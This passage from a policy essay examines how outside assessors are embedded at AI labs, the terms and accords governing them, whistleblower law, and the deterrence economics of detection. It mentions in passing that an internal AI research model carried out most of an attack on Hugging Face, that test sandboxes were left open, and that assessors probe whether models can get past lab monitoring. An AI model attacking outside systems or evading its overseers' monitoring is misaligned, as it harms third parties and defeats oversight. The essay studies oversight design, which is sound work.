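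The case is awkward for AI because Goldman had no power to fire Segarra and, if she is right, the pressure came from her own employer. The six METR staff at Anthropic could be fearless and still depend on managers who want the company to let them back in next year. The six questions therefore need answers for both the individual assessor and the organisation that sends them.

### The terms on offer in late 2026

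Anthropic's terms are the most generous of the voluntary ones. They require evaluators to hold no equity in the company they evaluate and not to depend on it financially or operationally. Сизов (2026) reports further terms in a Ukrainian news article, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR's team gets company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic can't veto a publication, but it can remove information in narrow categories fixed beforehand, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of how its models are built. METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

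Narrow categories of redaction can still cover a lot of material, as the heavy redactions to METR's first assessment showed. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information that could speed up other developers. METR responded by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know what kind of evidence is missing.

Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and with Accenture, a consulting firm. Accenture is far too large to depend on Anthropic, so it would pass a test of financial independence. But the two companies are partners in bringing Anthropic's models to business customers, and a firm that helps sell a product has some interest in the product looking safe.

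OpenAI's terms are tighter, and they vary between assessors. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes the four areas and seven principles that the company set out for outside assessments in September 2026. One principle gives OpenAI time to fix problems before an assessor publishes them. That delay is reasonable for a working attack, but harder to justify for a finding that the company's report left something out.

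METR can set its own priorities at OpenAI, but only within a single large training run. Apollo Research's team can publish what an employee tells them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or the team can establish it some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, the team can say so, and Apollo regards this right to explain its own limits as essential to the deal. Nobody in the programme can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and one researcher criticised this omission when she spoke to NPR. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

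Transluce may not publish any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. This is a large exception, because an internal research model carried out most of the attack on Hugging Face. The unredacted report will go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which also hears disputes about access and redactions. People other than the executives will therefore read everything, but they are still part of OpenAI's own structure. On the sixth question, OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts of interest and for "cool off periods", which limit moves between the company and its assessors.

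The White House Accord on Super Intelligence applies to more companies and asks for less. President Trump signed it on 29 September 2026 with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists its four layers:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and how they behave, in training and in use.
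2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone above and oversees the repairs.

This is a sensible structure, and the fourth layer means that an external auditor's report has to go beyond the executive it criticises. But the accord creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said that companies should police themselves. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, calls the provision on independent assessment a giant loophole and asks who will audit the auditors. Her firm sells accredited AI assurance, so she would benefit from stricter rules, but her question is still a good one.

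The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they meet compulsory duties under the AI Act. Signatories agree to have qualified independent evaluators examine the severe risks of their most powerful models. They may skip this if the model is similar to one they have already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found nobody qualified. The Code's definition of independence rules out financial, operational or management dependence on the developer, but the developer still chooses the evaluators.

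In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading companies, and would let the government block risky training. Congress would have to settle most of the details.

| | Anthropic and METR | OpenAI's pilots | White House accord | EU Code of Practice | Amodei's proposed law |
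|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints | Anthropic | OpenAI, which also vets Transluce's staff | Each company | The developer | Congress would decide |
| Who pays | Evaluators may not depend on Anthropic | Transluce is unpaid; OpenAI covers its computing | Each company makes its own arrangements | Evaluators may not depend on the developer | Congress would decide |
| Who sets the scope | Broad access to study risks, incidents and practices | Agreed for each pilot; OpenAI rules on Transluce's further requests | Companies, within a duty to check their controls | The Code, which focuses on severe risks | The law |
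| Who can end it | Anthropic can withdraw access | Pilots expire after a fixed time | Any company can stop without legal penalty | The developer can use the exceptions | Companies couldn't lawfully opt out |
| Who controls publication | METR, with redactions in narrow categories | Assessors, with wider redactions and possible delays | Reports go to a board committee | Results go to the EU's AI Office | Congress would decide |
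| Where staff come from and go | No equity in Anthropic | Conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods | Each company makes its own arrangements | No management ties to the developer | Congress would decide |

In every arrangement already in force, the company picks its own assessor. That is the first thing the Gujarat experiment changed.

### Promises or laws

The best argument for voluntary assurance is how much of it appeared within a few months. Amodei promised embedded evaluators in September 2026, and METR had a team at Anthropic by the middle of October. No American law required this or specified how to do it. The terms have also improved quickly. A year before its embedded pilots, OpenAI's published terms let it approve what assessors wrote. Now its assessors can complain publicly about its redactions. A statute written in 2025 might have locked in the earlier terms, and companies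 would have had little reason to offer more than it required.

Cooperation may also produce better information. Apollo Research argues that many risks depend on a company's procedures and norms as much as on the model. An assessor learns about norms mostly from people who are willing to talk, and they might be less willing if every conversation could lead to a fine. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the Trump administration also prefers working with AI companies to regulating them. For now, then, supporters of outside assessment in the United States can accept voluntary assessment or wait for something better.

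Voluntary terms depend on a company's willingness to offer them, which can change. Anthropic and OpenAI made their promises under heavy public pressure after the summer's break-ins. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes the accord as a formal version of industry self-regulation. Basu reports that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility", while Amodei signed it but called it only "a start".

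A legal duty to admit assessors would reach the companies that least want them, which a voluntary scheme is most likely to miss. It would also protect willing companies, which now bear expense and embarrassment that their rivals can avoid. And it would stop companies from threatening to end the work, which is the main reason unpaid assessors are cautious.

Senate opponents blocked a bill for mandatory review on 29 September, the day Trump signed the accord. Like the whistleblower bill, it will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

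Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company would be using regulation for its own benefit. In the strongest version of this charge, a rich company asks for rules that it can easily afford to follow and its smaller rivals can't. The company also helps write the rules, because officials need outside expertise, and then advertises its compliance.

The charge looks weak on cost if the law applies only to large developers. A $1 million AAL-2 audit would cost 0.2% of the annual revenue at which SB 53 classes a developer as large. Amodei's plan would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, which would mainly burden whichever company is ahead. The charge would be much stronger against a law that made every start-up hire a team of embedded assessors.

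Capture is more likely to come through the choice of assessors. If the law accepted only assessors with experience inside a frontier company, the existing companies would in effect decide who could qualify, because they control who gets that experience. Standards written mostly by current assessors would have a similar problem. Several contributors to the auditing proposals by Brundage and colleagues work at METR, Apollo Research or Transluce. They know the subject as well as anyone, but their employers would get a lot of business if the proposals were adopted.

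Brundage and colleagues suggest an "auditor of auditors", a nonprofit that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation and whose standards the government would approve. Their model is the board that Congress created in 2002 to oversee financial auditors, after the collapse of the energy company Enron. They also want standard contract terms, so that companies can't shop around for a friendly auditor, and urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. Payment matters because American companies still choose and pay their own financial auditors, even with that board in place. Trump plans a 10-person board to oversee AI safety, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Whether it could oversee AI auditors in this way would depend on its powers and members.

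### Government assessors

A government could also assess developers itself. Its staff wouldn't depend on a company's goodwill for their income, and with the right law they could demand access, return without warning and impose penalties. They could use classified intelligence about cyberattacks or weapons, which no private assessor can count on seeing. If the danger is serious enough to justify blocking a training run, there is a good argument that the people who decide should answer to voters and courts.

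Segarra's case shows that public employees can be deferential too. Governments also make technical mistakes, as the UK's AI Security Institute did with its live internet access. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, which may be difficult for a government office. An American assessor might hesitate to report that one of the signatories was regulating itself badly if the president had just praised the industry's self-policing.

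Private assessors who work under a legal duty and are paid from a common pool would avoid some of these problems. They would still need the government to make companies give them access, so no version works well without a competent public body.

### A shortage of qualified people

All three approaches would draw on the same small group of people. METR already works with both Anthropic and OpenAI. The EU Code makes an exception for companies that can't find an evaluator, which suggests that its drafters expected a shortage. The exception also gives companies a slight incentive to want one.

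Six assessors at each of the accord's six signatories would make only 36 posts, but each of those people could probably earn far more working for an AI company. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions between assessors and AI companies. An assessor who had to wait two years before joining a company could forgo about $1.1 million at the pay of Anthropic's median engineer, minus whatever they earned in the meantime. A ban on hiring recent company staff as assessors would also exclude some of the people who know best where a red-team result might go missing.

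A shorter ban, covering only jobs at the company the person assessed, would deter fewer recruits and is close to the rule for senior bank examiners. An assessor could still go easy on that company in the hope of impressing the rest of the industry, but companies that want credible assessors might be more impressed by a tough one.

Access could limit outside assessment more than the number of assessors does. The investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't establish some things, largely because OpenAI restricted what they could run or search, and more assessors wouldn't have fixed that. New assessors are also hard to train while companies admit only a few established teams, because part of the skill is knowing what a frontier company's internal records look like.

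## When employees talk to outside assessors

The embedded assessor in Case C has a file of red-team results that looks complete. The employee knows that runs are missing but can't easily prove it, because the logs are on the company's servers and emailing them home could be grounds for dismissal. After they talk, the assessor can ask for the server logs from the relevant dates and check whether the employee is right.

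Outside assessors can find some flaws without a tip from an employee. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in March 2026 in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown weaknesses. But an assessor can't examine a test run that is missing from the file, or request a record without some idea that it exists. Charnock and colleagues therefore want assessors to have access to staff, through interviews, meetings and messaging channels, as well as to systems and documents.

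Employees also benefit from having an assessor to talk to. An embedded assessor can usually understand a red-team log, isn't the manager who approved it, and already has permission to see confidential material, so an employee can raise a concern without revealing a working attack to anyone who lacks that permission. The contractor in Case A could mention the open connection, and the assessor could check it that afternoon by trying to load a web page. The assessor might also find that the employee in Case C is mistaken, perhaps because the missing runs attacked a version of the safeguards that the company had already replaced. Learning this informally would leave the employee no reason to write to the attorney general, which also benefits the company.

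Apollo Research's team needs OpenAI's confirmation, or independent evidence, before it can publish what employees say. This rule stops an assessor from publishing one person's grievance as a finding, but it also makes such conversations riskier for employees. When the team asks OpenAI to confirm a claim, OpenAI learns that someone has made it and may be able to guess who. An assessor who wants to protect the source has to find independent evidence first.

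### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Journal's sources said the company accused them of giving confidential information to an outside AI safety organisation (Sinkewicz, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*).

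Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Balesni had also worked on the investigation and had helped found Apollo Research before joining OpenAI. Wang co-led OpenAI's programme on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use.

OpenAI first said that the three researchers had mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures. On 8 October, the researchers published a four-page letter to the company's safety oversight bodies. OpenAI replied the next day that a thorough investigation had found "they violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, 2026). It also said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

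The three researchers give a quite different account. Korbak says OpenAI told him in a meeting, not in writing, that it was firing him for the way he had communicated with METR. A security guard then took his badge and walked him out. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. In their letter in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni add that the investigation had no precedent, that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time", and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood.

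Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he discussed this work with board members and senior executives, checked with his managers, and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, an opinion article by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026), reports Balesni as saying that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations.

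Wang's account doesn't involve assessors. She says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting. When she no longer needed it, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department didn't. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

The letter also responds to rumours. The three deny leaking information for an article in The Information about a less monitorable model design, which they say undermined their own work. They say OpenAI never asked them about a board-level memo they had supposedly shared.

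According to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI said it had found a pattern of misconduct with a number of violations. It did not link the firings to METR or the Hugging Face attack, or disclose the specific reasons for them. Outsiders would need to know which policies the three broke, what information they shared, and who received it.

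OpenAI may have ordinary reasons for saying little, such as the privacy of former staff or the chance of a lawsuit. Both accounts could also be partly true, since someone whose job is to talk to METR can still tell METR something they shouldn't. But it's hard to see how OpenAI's policies on working with METR could have been clear if the company was still developing them. Dated copies of those policies would probably settle more of this dispute than another statement would.

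Koch and his co-authors emphasise the timing. Sam Altman endorsed employee-like access for outside evaluators on 12 September, OpenAI signed the White House accord on 29 September, and the firings came two days later. The sequence is embarrassing for OpenAI but is weak evidence of its motive, because a company about to admit more assessors has more reason to enforce its rules about what staff tell them. Koch runs an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, so he isn't a neutral observer.

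The three employees feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end its work with METR or reduce outside assessors' access. In NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI denied that it had abandoned its commitment to safety. In November it named METR as one of its four embedded assessors, so the worst of these fears didn't come true, though the access was narrower than Altman had promised. OpenAI's published protocols now include a section on discussions with employees, which partly meets the letter's request for clear rules on working with outside organisations.

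### Case C under the whistleblower laws

SB 53 protects a covered employee who reports to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. An assessor from METR or Apollo Research is none of these. California's general law, section 1102.5, has a similar list. The employee in Case C has told only the assessor, so they probably have no claim under either law.

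What the employee reported might well qualify for protection. A file that leaves out successful attacks could be a materially misleading statement about how the company manages catastrophic risk, which SB 53 forbids. But the law's whistleblower protection does not cover telling an outside assessor.

Small changes to the case would greatly affect the employee's legal position. If the assessor came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that tests AI models, the employee would have told a federal authority. If the employee had told a manager first, the law could protect that report, though the company could still claim that it fired the employee for the later conversation with the assessor. Section 1102.5 also covers someone whom the employer believes "may disclose" a violation to an agency. The employee could argue that the company expected them to tell the attorney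 general next, but would need evidence of what its managers believed.

Company policies can also fail to cover reports to private assessors. OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy names four government agencies to which employees may report, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and California's attorney general.

One argument for the employee is that the federal bill protects reports to a colleague with authority to "investigate, discover, or terminate the misconduct", and an embedded assessor has some authority to investigate. But the assessor isn't really a colleague, and the argument gets weaker as assessors become more independent. It would be hard to claim, for example, that Transluce works for OpenAI, since it takes no payment from OpenAI.

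The bill also protects "assisting in any investigation or judicial or administrative action", in the wording Gitau and colleagues quote. METR's work on the Hugging Face attack was an investigation in the ordinary sense. A court might still decide that Congress meant only official investigations, since the rest of the phrase is about courts and agencies.

Gitau and colleagues propose two amendments that together would nearly solve the problem. One would bring assessors under the bill, and the other would protect anyone who lawfully helps another covered person make a disclosure. If the assessor in Case C then took the matter to a regulator, the employee would have helped with a protected disclosure. But if the assessor got the company to correct the file without involving a regulator, which is usually a better outcome, the employee might still have no protection.

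Korbak could face the same difficulty even if his account is accurate. He says OpenAI objected to how he communicated with METR, and neither California law lists private assessors among those an employee can safely report to. To use either law, he would probably need to show that OpenAI fired him at least partly for a different report that the law protects.

### When the assessor finds the danger

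Assessors have little protection of their own. Gitau and colleagues point out that an evaluator may see a developer report its results selectively or mislead a regulator about them. But the evaluator works for METR or a similar organisation, not for the developer, so the federal bill wouldn't protect them against the developer.

A developer can't fire an assessor who works for another organisation, but it can refuse to approve them for the next visit, ask for a replacement, end the whole assessment, or sue for breach of confidentiality. Gitau and colleagues would therefore protect anyone to whom a developer grants access to a non-public AI system, or to related safety information, under a written agreement. They would also extend the ban on retaliation to any organisation that can influence the person's work through a contract, whether or not it pays them. Federal law already protects employees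 of government contractors and grant recipients who report wrongdoing, which provides a precedent.

Until the law changes, assessors have to rely on their contracts. Transluce can take a concern directly to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, but the terms it has published do not mention a regulator. Suppose Transluce finds that a model OpenAI uses only internally can get past the company's monitoring. It can tell the committee everything but can't publish the result. If the committee does nothing, the assessors must either keep quiet or risk breaking their agreement. The 2016 federal trade secrets law would help them go to the government only if they suspected a violation of law.

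Charnock and colleagues recommend that serious or unresolved concerns go to the board or a similar body, and that the most serious go to a government body if the company's own governance fails to address them. They expect the government route to come as embedded assessment matures. It would be better to include it in the first contracts, because a company will be much less willing to agree to it once an assessor has something to report.

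### Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations inspectors at nuclear power plants, and Charnock and colleagues cite its access rule as a precedent for embedded assessment. A plant must give inspectors "immediate unfettered access, equivalent to access provided regular plant employees", and an office where nobody outside can see or overhear a conversation. Plant staff may not announce that an inspector has arrived unless the inspector asks them to.

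Other NRC rules protect conversations between workers and inspectors. Inspectors may consult workers privately, and workers may privately report suspected violations to them. Plants and their contractors may not punish someone for this or use employment agreements to discourage it. The information a plant gives the NRC must be "complete and accurate in all material respects". Case C would be fairly simple at a nuclear plant, because the incomplete file would break that rule and the employee would have spoken to a government inspector.

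The system has still failed at times, because good access doesn't help much if inspectors fail to act on what they learn. In the early 1990s George Galatis, an engineer at the company that ran the Millstone plant in Connecticut, objected that the company routinely moved all of one reactor's fuel into a storage pool at once, contrary to the reactor's licence. The NRC had inspectors at Millstone throughout, but his complaint became widely known only when Time put it on its cover in 1996. Later that year the NRC ordered the owner to have an independent organisation oversee how it treated employees who raised safety concerns.

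American securities law puts more emphasis on what a company tells its auditor. Under an SEC rule adopted after the Enron scandal, directors, officers and people acting under their direction may not "coerce, manipulate, mislead, or fraudulently influence" the auditor of the company's accounts. Leaving out an important fact can also break the law. If the same rule applied to AI companies, the manager who removed the failed safeguards from the file in Case C would face more legal risk than the employee who mentioned it.

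Financial auditors also have a duty to report probable illegal acts. An auditor who finds one must make sure that the board's audit committee knows. If the act has a serious effect on the accounts and the company doesn't deal with it, the auditor reports to the full board, which has one business day to inform the SEC. If the board doesn't, the auditor must inform the SEC directly. The law also bars private lawsuits over what the auditor says in that report. These rules mean auditors don't have to choose between their client and the regulator.

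| | Nuclear plants | Company accounts | OpenAI's pilot with Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who listens | Government inspectors | Private auditors | A private nonprofit |
| Can staff talk to them safely? | Yes, with legal protection and a private office | The main whistleblower law doesn't name outside auditors as recipients | Probably no protection under SB 53 |
| Must the company be truthful? | Yes, in all material respects | Yes, directors and officers may not mislead auditors | SB 53 forbids some misleading statements about catastrophic risk |
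| Where serious findings go | The NRC | The board, then the SEC | OpenAI executives and a board committee |

Both older systems rest on compulsory inspection, which makes them difficult to copy. If misleading an AI assessor were illegal but having one were optional, a cautious company might stop inviting assessors. Illinois's SB 315, which Charnock and colleagues quote, is a better starting point because it requires large frontier developers to hire a third party every year to audit their compliance with the law's safety framework requirements. Since the audit is required, a ban on misleading the auditor wouldn't give a company a reason to avoid it.

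### Inspections that hide the source

A legal right to speak doesn't stop a company from working out who spoke, and some employees will stay silent for that reason. The economists Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel studied this problem in *Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (2019). In their model, a wrongdoer can threaten a witness but can't see whether the witness has reported, only whether an authority intervenes. If the authority intervenes only after a report, any intervention reveals that the witness reported, so the wrongdoer can threaten to punish the witness whenever the authority intervenes.

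A simplified model shows why inspecting sometimes without a report would help. Let *a* be the chance of an inspection after a report, *b* the chance without one, and *H* the harm the wrongdoer will do to the witness after any inspection. Reporting increases the witness's expected harm by (*a* − *b*)*H*. If inspectors follow up every report and never come otherwise, the increase is *H*. If they also come 40% of the time without a report, it falls to 0.6*H*. The threat also becomes more burdensome for the wrongdoer, who now has to punish witnesses who kept quiet.

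Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that an authority should not let its interventions depend too closely on reports. At AI companies, it makes more sense to achieve this by adding routine inspections than by ignoring some reports, which would be reckless when a report is about an open sandbox. Their model also shows why a low number of reports is hard to interpret, since it can result from either good behaviour or effective threats.

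*Monitoring Harassment in Organizations* (2023), a field experiment by Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues, found that workers reported more harassment when they could plausibly deny having complained. The researchers surveyed workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone. For some workers, the survey automatically recorded a random share of answers as complaints, so a recorded complaint didn't prove that the worker had made one. After accounting for the false complaints, reports of physical harassment rose from 1.5% of workers to about 6%, and of sexual harassment from 1.8% to nearly 7%. Garment workers and AI researchers have very different jobs, but both may reasonably fear that a manager will trace a complaint back to them.

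This example estimates how much cover routine inspections could give the employee in Case C. Suppose the company thinks there is a 10% chance in any month that someone tells the assessor about discarded test runs, and that the assessor always requests the records after such a tip. The assessor also requests them as a routine check in a share *s* of the months without a tip. When a request arrives, the probability that somebody talked is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9*s*), by Bayes' rule. The last column assumes that five people knew about the runs and that the company suspects them equally.

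| Months with a routine request | Chance that somebody talked | Suspicion of each person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 20% |
| 10% | 53% | 11% |
| 30% | 27% | 5% |
| 50% | 18% | 4% |
| All | 10% | 2% |

Even a routine check in one month out of ten nearly halves the company's certainty that an employee talked to the assessor. If the assessor requests the records every month, the company learns nothing from the request, and its estimate stays at the original 10%.

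This works only if a request made after a tip looks routine. If the assessor asks for 30 particular runs from one afternoon in March, and a routine check would pick exactly those runs only 1% of the time, the chance that somebody talked goes back up to 92%. The assessor should instead ask for every discarded run from that quarter, including the 30. A register of tests would make this an ordinary request.

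Like anonymity, cover weakens an employee's legal case against retaliation, because a company that was only 5% suspicious of each person could more plausibly deny knowing who had spoken. Most employees are probably still better off with cover, since avoiding punishment is better than having a strong case afterwards.

### What a rule would need

A rule to protect conversations with assessors would need at least the following terms:

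- It covers anyone who works on the tests, including contractors.
- It applies only to assessors named in a written agreement with the developer, so that staff know in advance whom they can talk to.
- It covers information that the speaker reasonably believes is relevant to the assessment, including the fact that something is missing from the records, even if nobody has broken a law.
- Staff can speak privately, and the company may not require them to report the conversation or bring a manager.
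- Staff tell the assessor where the evidence is and don't copy it. The assessor reads it on the company's systems.
- The company may not knowingly mislead the assessor or leave out important results.
- Assessors can take serious, unresolved dangers to a named government office, and the developer may not punish them or their employer for it.

The agreement should also set out these rules before the assessment begins. Otherwise, staff could be working under policies that the company is still writing, which Korbak and colleagues say happened during the Hugging Face investigation.

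The companies' best objection is that such a rule would allow leaks. METR works with both OpenAI and Anthropic, and its staff have friends at AI companies. An employee could describe a secret training method to an assessor, claim that it was relevant to safety, and escape discipline. The assessor might visit a rival the following month. A good researcher can remember the main idea without stealing a file. The company might never find out, since the conversation would be private.

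Charnock and colleagues suggest several ways to protect intellectual property, including vetting assessors, limiting what they take off site, and requiring cooling-off periods before they change jobs. These fit the rule well. They also suggest supervising assessors' activity, which is reasonable when an assessor is using a sensitive system. But if a company employee sat in on every interview, staff could no longer warn assessors privately.

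Some confidential information would still leak, but the amount should be small because the company has already chosen to let these assessors see confidential material, and they would still owe it a duty of confidentiality. The rule also wouldn't protect an employee who sent an assessor source code or discussed a training method that had nothing to do with the assessment. Leakage is a much stronger objection to a broader rule that protected conversations with any outside safety organisation.

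Going by their own accounts, the rule would have applied differently to the three people OpenAI fired. It would probably have covered Korbak's conversations with METR about the Hugging Face attack. It wouldn't have covered Balesni's work with other companies, because those companies weren't assessing OpenAI, and it wouldn't have applied to Wang's access to an executive's email.

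## Whether detection deters, and whether it discourages testing

When an employee tells an assessor about missing test runs, the assessor can get the file corrected. It would be better still if the manager who considered omitting the runs had included them for fear of being caught. This is deterrence, in which people avoid doing something because they expect to lose more than they would gain.

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard model of deterrence in 1968. Suppose a company would gain *g* from a shortcut and has a chance *p* of being caught. The penalty *F* is everything it would lose if caught, including customers and staff as well as fines. If the company cares only about money, it avoids the shortcut when *pF* is greater than *g*.

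### Insiders and assessors together

Let *w* be the chance that an insider exposes the shortcut and *a* the chance that an assessor does. The shortcut stays hidden only if neither exposes it, so if the two events are independent, the chance of exposure is *p* = 1 − (1 − *w*)(1 − *a*).

Suppose a developer is about to test a model without safeguards and could skip the checks on its sandboxes. Skipping them would bring the release forward, which is worth $20 million, and getting caught would cost $50 million. Insiders have a 20% chance of exposing the shortcut and assessors have a 30% chance.

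The expected penalty is $10 million with insiders alone and $15 million with assessors alone, and neither is enough to make the company do the checks. With both, the chance of detection is 1 − 0.8 × 0.7, or 44%, and the expected penalty rises to $22 million, which is enough. Someone who studied either remedy on its own at this company could conclude that it was useless.

Now suppose that fear of retaliation cuts the chance that insiders expose skipped checks to 5%. The overall chance of detection falls to 33.5% and the expected penalty to $16.75 million, so the company skips the checks. Deterring it would then require raising the assessors' chance of detection to about 37%, or the penalty to about $60 million.

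Nobody has good estimates of these chances for a real AI company, and the example is deliberately close to the threshold. If the early release were worth $200 million, a $50 million penalty wouldn't deter the company even if it were certain to be caught.

### Where the model breaks down

Insiders' and assessors' chances of catching a shortcut may not be independent. Suppose half of all shortcuts leave traces that both groups can see, and the other half leave none. Insiders catch 40% of the visible ones and assessors catch 60%, so their averages are still 20% and 30%. But together they catch only 38% of all shortcuts, because they overlap on the visible half and both miss the rest. If each group instead caught shortcuts from a different half, with the same averages, together they would catch 50%.

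| Who might expose the shortcut | Chance of detection | Expected penalty | Is a $20 million gain deterred? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insiders alone | 20% | $10 million | No |
| Assessors alone | 30% | $15 million | No |
| Both, independently | 44% | $22 million | Yes |
| Both, but insiders fear retaliation | 33.5% | $16.75 million | No |
| Both, with the same blind spots | 38% | $19 million | No |
| Both, with opposite blind spots | 50% | $25 million | Yes |

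An assessor who reads the same summaries as the staff will probably miss the same things, so an assessor adds more by trying the sandbox connection or repeating some of the attacks. Staff and assessors would probably both miss the problem in Case B, since both could read the training records without noticing it.

The model also assumes that somebody decided to take the shortcut. Anthropic and its contractor Irregular didn't know that their test environments were open, so there was no decision to deter. A penalty can still affect whether a company looks for such faults. If there is a 2% chance that a sandbox is open, and an open one carries an expected penalty of $22 million, a check is worth up to $440,000 to the company. But the company has this incentive only if it is liable for faults it should have found. If it is liable only for faults it knew about, checking creates the risk of a penalty.

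Managers also don't face the same penalties as the company. A manager who skips the checks may get a bonus for an early release and leave before the company pays a fine. Some accidents happen even when everyone has taken reasonable care, and punishing those adds to the burden of testing without making anyone more careful.

### Evidence from accounts and factories

Evidence from other fields suggests that exposure can change what companies do. In *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting and Tax Aggressiveness* (2017), Jaron Wilde compared public companies whose employees had complained to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration, which also handles retaliation claims under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, with similar companies that hadn't faced such allegations. The accused companies became less likely to misreport their accounts and less aggressive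 in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years.

This is encouraging but not conclusive, because whistleblowers don't pick firms at random. If people tend to complain when misconduct is at its worst, some improvement would follow even without a complaint. The accused firms might also have become better at hiding misconduct. The study is about firms that a whistleblower had already accused, so it is weak evidence about firms that merely fear an accusation.

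Matthew Johnson's *Regulation by Shaming* (2020) has a stronger design and looks at other firms. In 2009 OSHA began issuing press releases about workplaces whose safety fines exceeded a cutoff, $40,000 in most regions. Workplaces fined just above and just below the cutoff are probably similar, except that OSHA publicised the violations of those above it. Johnson compared violations at other workplaces near each group. After a press release, inspectors found 73% fewer violations at workplaces in the same industry within five kilometres. He estimated that OSHA would have needed 210 extra inspections to improve compliance as much as one press release did.

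Frontier developers are even more aware of one another than neighbouring factory owners are. Anthropic began searching its own test records two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. That looks like the effect Johnson measured, but it is one case, and Anthropic may have acted more out of concern than fear. Workplace safety also has detailed rules on what a factory owner must fix, whereas a developer that reads about a rival's bad training run may not know whether it has made the same mistake.

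The Gujarat experiment also suggested that exposure works best on those who have reason to fear the penalties, so the size of the available penalties matters.

### The fines in SB 53

California's SB 53 sets civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. According to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), these penalties apply when a large developer breaks the law's rules on safety frameworks, required documents, incident reports or misleading statements. Smaller frontier developers share some of these duties, but this part of the law sets no fine for breaking them.

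With the 44% chance of detection in the example, the expected penalty from a $1 million fine is $440,000. That might persuade a company to file a form on time, but it wouldn't outweigh a $20 million gain. The law doesn't specify how to count violations. A misleading score that appears in a system card, a blog post and a letter to an official might count as three, but the state would need 50 to reach the $50 million in the example.

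Earlier proposals were tougher. According to a California State Assembly analysis, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million. SB 1047, a broader bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, tied penalties to the cost of the computing power used to train the model. The limits were 10% of that cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model trained with $500 million of computing power, the limits would have been $50 million and $150 million. SB 1047 would also have required annual independent audits, which would have raised the chance of detection.

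Only the attorney general can sue for the SB 53 penalty. Fortune's *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of breaking the law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, which OpenAI denied. The group could publicise its accusation but couldn't sue under SB 53. The chance of a fine therefore depends on the priorities of the attorney general's office, as well as on whether anyone detects the violation.

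Fining a company for breaking its safety framework also gives it a reason to weaken the framework. SB 53 allows a company to do so if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, sued the OpenAI Foundation and the company it oversees, OpenAI Group PBC, over the Hugging Face attack. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites two laws much older and broader than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law covers interference with rights that a community shares.

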